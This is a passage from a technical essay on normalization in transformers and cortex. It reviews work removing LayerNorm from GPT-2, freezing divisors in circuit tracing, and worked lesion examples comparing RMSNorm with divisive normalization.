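A more drastic way to rule out rescaling is to use a model whose divisors don't depend on the input. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made one from GPT-2 small by replacing each divisor with a constant, its average over a few texts. Unlike freezing a divisor at its value on the current input, this changes the model's computation even when no part is silenced. Replacing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair.

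Heimersheim therefore replaced the divisors one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. The first token of a text initially needed its own constant, because its stream is much longer than the others. The process used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one graphics processor. On OpenWebText, the web text used for this training, the final loss was 3.000, against 2.966 for a copy that was trained the same way but kept LayerNorm. On a second dataset the gap was slightly larger, at 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is comparable to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

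*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to the larger GPT-2 models. An extra penalty during training pushed the stream toward a similar length at every position. The next table gives the increase in loss relative to comparison models that keep LayerNorm. The Pile is a broader collection of text than OpenWebText, and the filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText.

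| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, against a fine-tuned copy | Filtered Pile, against a fine-tuned copy | Filtered Pile, against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.067 means the model gives the correct token about 6.5% less probability on average (geometric mean). The gap did not grow with model size, but longer training did not close it, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small, lasting benefit. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the largest model tested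 has 1.5 billion parameters.

Removing LayerNorm made direct attribution exact, and fine-tuning alone did not cause the improvement. In the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small that kept LayerNorm, the average error was 58% of the average effect, slightly worse than the 49% in the original model.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an experimenter copied an internal activation from one prompt into another. On 480 prompts about names, its estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. The main errors therefore probably come from attention and the MLPs, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm because the gradient through it vanishes along the direction of the residual stream.

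The confidence neurons had no divisor to change, and the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The paper suggests that disabling these neurons explains only part of this change, because other components now receive inputs that vary more in size.

### The special role of the final normalization

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also failed badly on a few texts. Its median loss on the unfiltered Pile was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but its average loss was 130. Nearly all of that average came from a handful of sequences where the model gave extremely high probability to wrong tokens.

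Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, offer a likely explanation. Without a final normalization, doubling the length of the stream doubles every logit. This lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, so training pushes the logits towards ever larger values. With a final normalization, the stream's length doesn't affect the logits, so training cannot lower the loss just by making the stream longer.

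Kanavalau and colleagues faded out the divisors together instead of removing them one by one. In one version of GPT-2 XL they kept the final LayerNorm, and in another they removed it but penalized any departure of the stream's length from a fixed target. On the unfiltered Pile, these versions had average losses of 2.53 and 2.65, against 2.47 for the fine-tuned copy with every LayerNorm intact. Both avoided the extreme failure, which is good evidence that an uncontrolled scale had caused it.

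Their models would also refine the test suggested earlier, which repeats ablations in models without LayerNorm. Experimenters could ablate the same head in an ordinary model, in one that keeps only its final LayerNorm and so has no rescaling in earlier layers, and in one with no rescaling at all.

Neither Heimersheim nor *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a measurement of self-repair in any of these models, and no one else seems to have published one. Any repair in a model without LayerNorm would have to come from components that changed their own output. But the amount of such repair might differ from that in the original model, because training without LayerNorm changes more than the divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the first token's stream reaches a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that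 direct much of their attention to the first token also falls, from 55% to 45%.

The fairest comparison for models without LayerNorm would be the fine-tuned copies that kept it, since fine-tuning alone weakened the confidence neurons and may have altered backup heads too. Even then, a difference in self-repair could come from what the model learned after the divisors were removed, rather than directly from their absence.

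### Frozen divisors in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, a method for mapping how a model reaches an answer, leaves the model's weights unchanged and freezes the divisors during the analysis. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the MLPs, built from units called features that are often easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they record the model's attention patterns and normalization divisors and hold them at those values. They also add back whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, so the output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt.

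With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. Suppose two earlier features write 3 and 1 in the direction that a later feature reads, and the divisor is 2. Their contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, so the later feature receives 2. If the divisor could change, removing the second feature might lower it to 1.9, and the first feature's contribution would rise to 1.58. The later feature's input would then fall by 0.42 instead of 0.5, and the first feature's contribution would depend on whether the second was present. Freezing the divisor gives each connection a single value for a given prompt, so the whole computation can be drawn as a graph.

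The graph then shows what each feature contributed, but not necessarily how the output would change without it. It also omits any influence through the divisor, so a feature that acted like a confidence neuron would appear to have almost no effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues discuss at length what they miss by freezing attention, such as why the model attended to one word and not another, but their discussion of limitations does not cover the frozen divisors.

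They tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. Changes in the divisors could contribute to these errors, but the tests do not separate the effect of those changes from that of errors in the substitute features.

Their choice of intervention may reduce the problem, because they often reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero. Reversing a feature at right angles to the rest of the stream leaves the divisor unchanged, as in the earlier example of a swapped neuron. Setting it to zero would amplify everything else, an effect the graph cannot predict.

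Heimersheim argued that freezing divisors during analysis probably hides little of importance, since GPT-2 small can learn to work without them. But a model that has adapted to a constant divisor is weak evidence about how a changing divisor affects the original model. The original breaks when constants replace all its divisors, and its confidence neurons depend on the final divisor. The argument is stronger for features that push towards a particular answer, because all answers share the final divisor, so it cannot favor one over another.

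Experiments also support freezing for that purpose. Freezing the divisors made the backup heads in GPT-2 small easier to detect, and Gong and colleagues got almost the same detection score (0.978 instead of 0.983) when they also froze the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. *DifFRACT* (2026) also stores and freezes LayerNorm divisors, but to trace features in image-generation models rather than language models, with a separate graph for each generation step.

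## The same lesion under both equations

Experimenters measured the cortical and transformer losses in different ways, so their results can't show how much of the contrast comes from the equations. A small example applies the same lesion to both equations. Three contributors, A, B and C, have strengths of 6, 3 and 2, and the lesion silences A. In cortex, the strengths are the drives of three neurons that share one normalization pool. In a transformer, they are the lengths of three components' output vectors, which are at right angles to one another and sum to the residual stream.

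### Silencing the strongest of three

RMSNorm scales the stream to a fixed length. Setting that length to 1 simplifies the arithmetic without changing any ratio. The intact stream has a length of √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7, and without A its length is √13, or about 3.61.

For the neurons, the example uses an exponent of 2, equal weights, a gain of 1 and a squared semi-saturation constant of 11. The divisor is 11 + 49 = 60 before the silencing and 11 + 13 = 24 after it.

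| | Unit length, intact | Unit length, A silenced | Divisive normalization, intact | Divisive normalization, A silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.857 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| B | 0.429 | 0.832 | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.286 | 0.555 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| Divisor | 7 | 3.61 | 60 | 24 |
| Growth of B and C | | 1.94 times | | 2.5 times |

Unit-length scaling fully restores the output's total length after the lesion, from 0.52 with the divisor frozen to 1 with it free. But the cosine between the outputs before and after the lesion is only 0.52 in both cases. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

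Under divisive normalization, the summed response starts at 0.817. Silencing A would lower it to 0.217 if the divisor were frozen, but lowers it only to 0.542 when the divisor is free to change, so rescaling hides 54% of the loss. The pattern changes more than under unit-length scaling, with a cosine of 0.26, because squaring the drives raises A's share of the intact total from 55% to 73%.

Part of the gap between 100% and 54% comes from comparing a length with a sum. If a logit weighted all three components equally, it would be proportional to the sum of their scaled outputs. That sum is 1.57 in the intact model. After the lesion, it is 0.71 with the divisor frozen and 1.39 with it free, so the hidden fraction is 78%.

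### Squaring one equation gives the other

It may seem odd that B and C grow more under divisive normalization although it hides less. The two growth factors describe different quantities, as the square of the unit-length formula makes clear:

uᵢ = xᵢ / √(Σₖ xₖ²)

uᵢ² = xᵢ² / (Σₖ xₖ²)

The second line is the divisive normalization equation with an exponent of 2, equal weights, a gain of 1 and no constant (σ = 0). The squared outputs of unit-length scaling therefore equal the responses of a normalization pool with those settings. In the example, they grow by a factor of 1.94², or 3.77. Adding the constant of 11 reduces that factor to 2.5.

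The circuit that Rawat and colleagues analysed contains both versions. When every input gain is 1, an excitatory cell's membrane potential, measured from its firing threshold, settles at

yⱼ = zⱼ / √(σ² + Σₖ wⱼₖ zₖ²)

where z is the input drive and w the pool weight. The firing rate is the square of this potential. RMSNorm thus resembles the potentials more closely than the rates. In the example, B's and C's potentials grow by √2.5, or 1.58 times, compared with 1.94 times under unit-length scaling. On this like-for-like comparison, the constant makes the survivors grow less.

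Squaring also discards the sign, so drives of 3 and −3 give the same rate. The circuit keeps the sign by using pairs of neurons with opposite preferences, and only one neuron in each pair fires at a time. Neurons with opposite receptive fields sit next to each other in visual cortex, and Rawat and colleagues hypothesize that similar pairs exist throughout the neocortex.

### Earlier comparisons

Several researchers had already related the two families of normalization, mostly to improve artificial networks or to explain learning. Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote batch normalization, LayerNorm and divisive normalization as versions of one formula. It subtracts an average from each unit's input to give v, then divides v by

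√(σ² + average of v² over the pool)

Divisive normalization averages over a unit's neighbours instead of over training examples or a whole layer. It also allows σ to be above zero, whereas standard batch normalization and LayerNorm set it to zero. *Training Faster by Separating Modes of Variation in Batch-normalized Models* (2018) describes divisive normalization as a local version of LayerNorm.

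Ren and colleagues then added a nonzero σ to LayerNorm, along with a penalty that favoured sparse activity, and the combination improved results in both image-recognition and recurrent networks. They argue that σ helps by letting a unit's response range from nearly linear to strongly saturated. With a larger σ, rescaling would also hide less of a lesion in such a network, though they did not test this.

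Layer normalization subtracts a mean, which Heeger's equation does not, and the difference matters when an experimenter silences a single unit. If three units in a layer have inputs of 6, 3 and 2, their distances from the mean are 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67. Setting the first input to zero changes these to −1.67, 1.33 and 0.33, so the second and third units move from below average to above it. Multiplying both units' values by a common factor could not produce this change. This problem does not arise for whole components in a transformer once researchers fold the subtraction into the weights, as described earlier.

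The two equations are similar but were introduced for different purposes. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018) point out in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that neuroscientists developed divisive normalization to describe recorded responses, whereas machine-learning researchers introduced LayerNorm to speed up training. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, included a simple form of divisive normalization inspired by neuroscience, but a later study of deeper networks found that this step did not significantly improve accuracy.

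LayerNorm is still closer to sensory systems than batch normalization is. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* describes a model of human listening that uses LayerNorm because LayerNorm's divisor depends on the current stimulus and not on the training data. Rescaling after a lesion also requires a divisor that depends on the current stimulus.

Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021), in *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, draw parallels at the scale of a neuron's activity, its synaptic weights, a layer and a whole network. They call the artificial and biological methods functionally equivalent because both push a network towards using all its neurons equally. But their biological examples centre on homeostatic plasticity, which adjusts neurons and synapses to keep activity within a range. This repair is slow,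 so we can infer little from the equivalence about what happens within a single trial.

Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) linked inhibition to LayerNorm more directly in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*. They trained image-recognition networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units on pictures of clothing at varying brightness. One group of inhibitory units learned to subtract from the excitatory activity and another to divide it, bringing its mean close to 0 and its variance close to 1, as in LayerNorm.

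Normalizing the activity alone did not reproduce LayerNorm's benefit for learning. The benefit returned when Eyono and colleagues also normalized the error signals that adjust the weights during training. Subtracting the mean from those signals was enough. They caution that this may be specific to the task, in which the main disturbance was a uniform shift in brightness.

This pool draws on the layer's inputs, which matters for lesions. The inhibitory units predict the layer's mean and variance from the activity of the layer below, and receive nothing from the units they normalize. If A, B and C were units in such a layer, silencing A's output would leave the divisor at 7. B and C would stay at 0.429 and 0.286, so rescaling would not hide any of the loss.

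### Where the analogy fails

Even when the cortical divisor does depend on the silenced neuron, the two systems differ in ways that change how much rescaling can hide.

| Difference | Cortex | Transformer | Hiding in cortex, compared with a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the divisor | Large enough to matter, especially for faint stimuli | Tiny, typically about 0.00001 | Weaker |
| Cancellation | Firing rates can only add to the pool | Vectors can reinforce or cancel one another | Weaker than for aligned vectors, stronger than for opposed ones |
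| Pool | Local, and often weighted by tuning | The whole stream at one token | Weaker for neurons outside the pool, stronger for those that weight the silenced neuron heavily |
| Delay | Often tens of milliseconds | None | Weaker at first |
| Feedback | Survivors affect one another until the circuit settles | A single pass, in which only later computations can respond | Weaker if survivors lose excitation, stronger if they escape inhibition |

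Because of the constant, how much of the loss divisive normalization hides in cortex depends on the strength of the stimulus. If a fainter stimulus reduces all three drives in the example to a tenth, divisive normalization hides only about 1% of the loss in the summed response, while unit-length scaling hides exactly as much as before.

In the example, the components' outputs were at right angles, but cancellation between them would change the result. B and C together have a length of 3.61. If A pointed in the same direction as their sum, the intact stream would have a length of 9.61, and removing A would enlarge B and C by a factor of 2.66 instead of 1.94. If A pointed in the opposite direction, the intact stream would have a length of only 2.39, and removing A would lengthen the stream and shrink B and C by about a third.

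A normalization pool cannot produce that reversal through the divisor alone. In the circuit of Rawat and colleagues, drives of 6 and −6 each add 36 to the pool, so silencing either neuron reduces the divisor. Signals can still cancel in cortex, but earlier, in the weighted sum that sets each neuron's drive.

Pools in cortex may also change with the image. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz added flexible normalization to AlexNet, extending a model that had helped predict V1 responses to natural images. Surround units contribute to the divisor only to the extent that the model infers a statistical dependence between their activity and that of the centre. This dependence tends to be strong within a uniform texture and weak across an object's border.

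Suppose that B and C respond to the centre of an image and A to the surround, and, for simplicity, that A is either fully in their pool or fully outside it. Within a uniform texture, A is in the pool, and silencing it multiplies the responses of B and C by 2.5. At a border, A is outside the pool, and B and C respond at 0.375 and 0.167 whether or not A is silenced. The effect of the lesion would therefore depend on the image. In a transformer, the pool always covers the whole stream, although the sizes and directions of the contributions vary with the text.

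The delay, which a transformer doesn't have, affects short measurements most. If the cortical divisor kept its old value for 50 milliseconds after A fell silent and then jumped to its new value, the hidden fraction over the first 100 milliseconds would be 27% instead of 54%.

Feedback need not change the final result, because the recurrent ORGaNICs circuits described earlier can settle at exactly the responses given by the normalization equation. The result would change if A also excited B and C. If losing A lowered their drives by a fifth, the hidden fraction of the summed response would fall from 54% to 36%.

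The constant in the divisor matters here too, because without it, rescaling completely hides any loss that the survivors share equally. If B and C also shrank by a fifth under unit-length scaling, which has no such constant, the stream would still return to a length of 1, with B and C at the same values as before.

### Freezing the divisor

Freezing is simple in a transformer because the model calculates its divisors explicitly. GPT-2 small calculates 25 of them for each token, two in each of its 12 layers and one at the end. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* gives the formula for freezing the last one. The experimenter subtracts the ablated stream's own mean but divides by the intact stream's standard deviation. Nothing else in the calculation changes, and the model can process the same text again without the trial-to-trial variation seen in animals, so the comparison is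 exact apart from rounding errors.

Removing LayerNorm changes more than the divisor, as noted earlier, so it is not an equivalent control. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating the three strongest confidence neurons in the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small that kept LayerNorm brought its output entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the version without LayerNorm. The two models' prediction losses still differed by about 0.06.

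In a simulated cortical circuit, one can also freeze the divisor exactly. In the equations of Rawat and colleagues, the inhibitory cells' potentials store the divisor. Keeping them at 60 while silencing A would leave B and C at their original rates of 0.150 and 0.067.

In a living brain, no known group of cells holds the whole divisor, and several of the mechanisms described earlier may contribute to it. To keep the divisor fixed, an experimenter would have to hold all the signals involved at their original values after the silencing had changed the activity that drives them. Holding only the interneurons steady would not be enough, because a surviving neuron could still lose excitation from the silenced one. The original values would also be uncertain, since neural activity varies between trials even with the same stimulus.

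The fly's antennal lobe offers the closest approximation, because Olsen and colleagues could control a projection neuron's direct and lateral inputs independently. In principle, an experimenter could silence one type of receptor neuron, then add an odour that drives other types until total receptor activity returned to its original level. If the odour did not excite the recorded neuron's own receptors, the neuron's divisor should stay roughly constant, though not exactly, because total receptor activity does not fully determine lateral inhibition.
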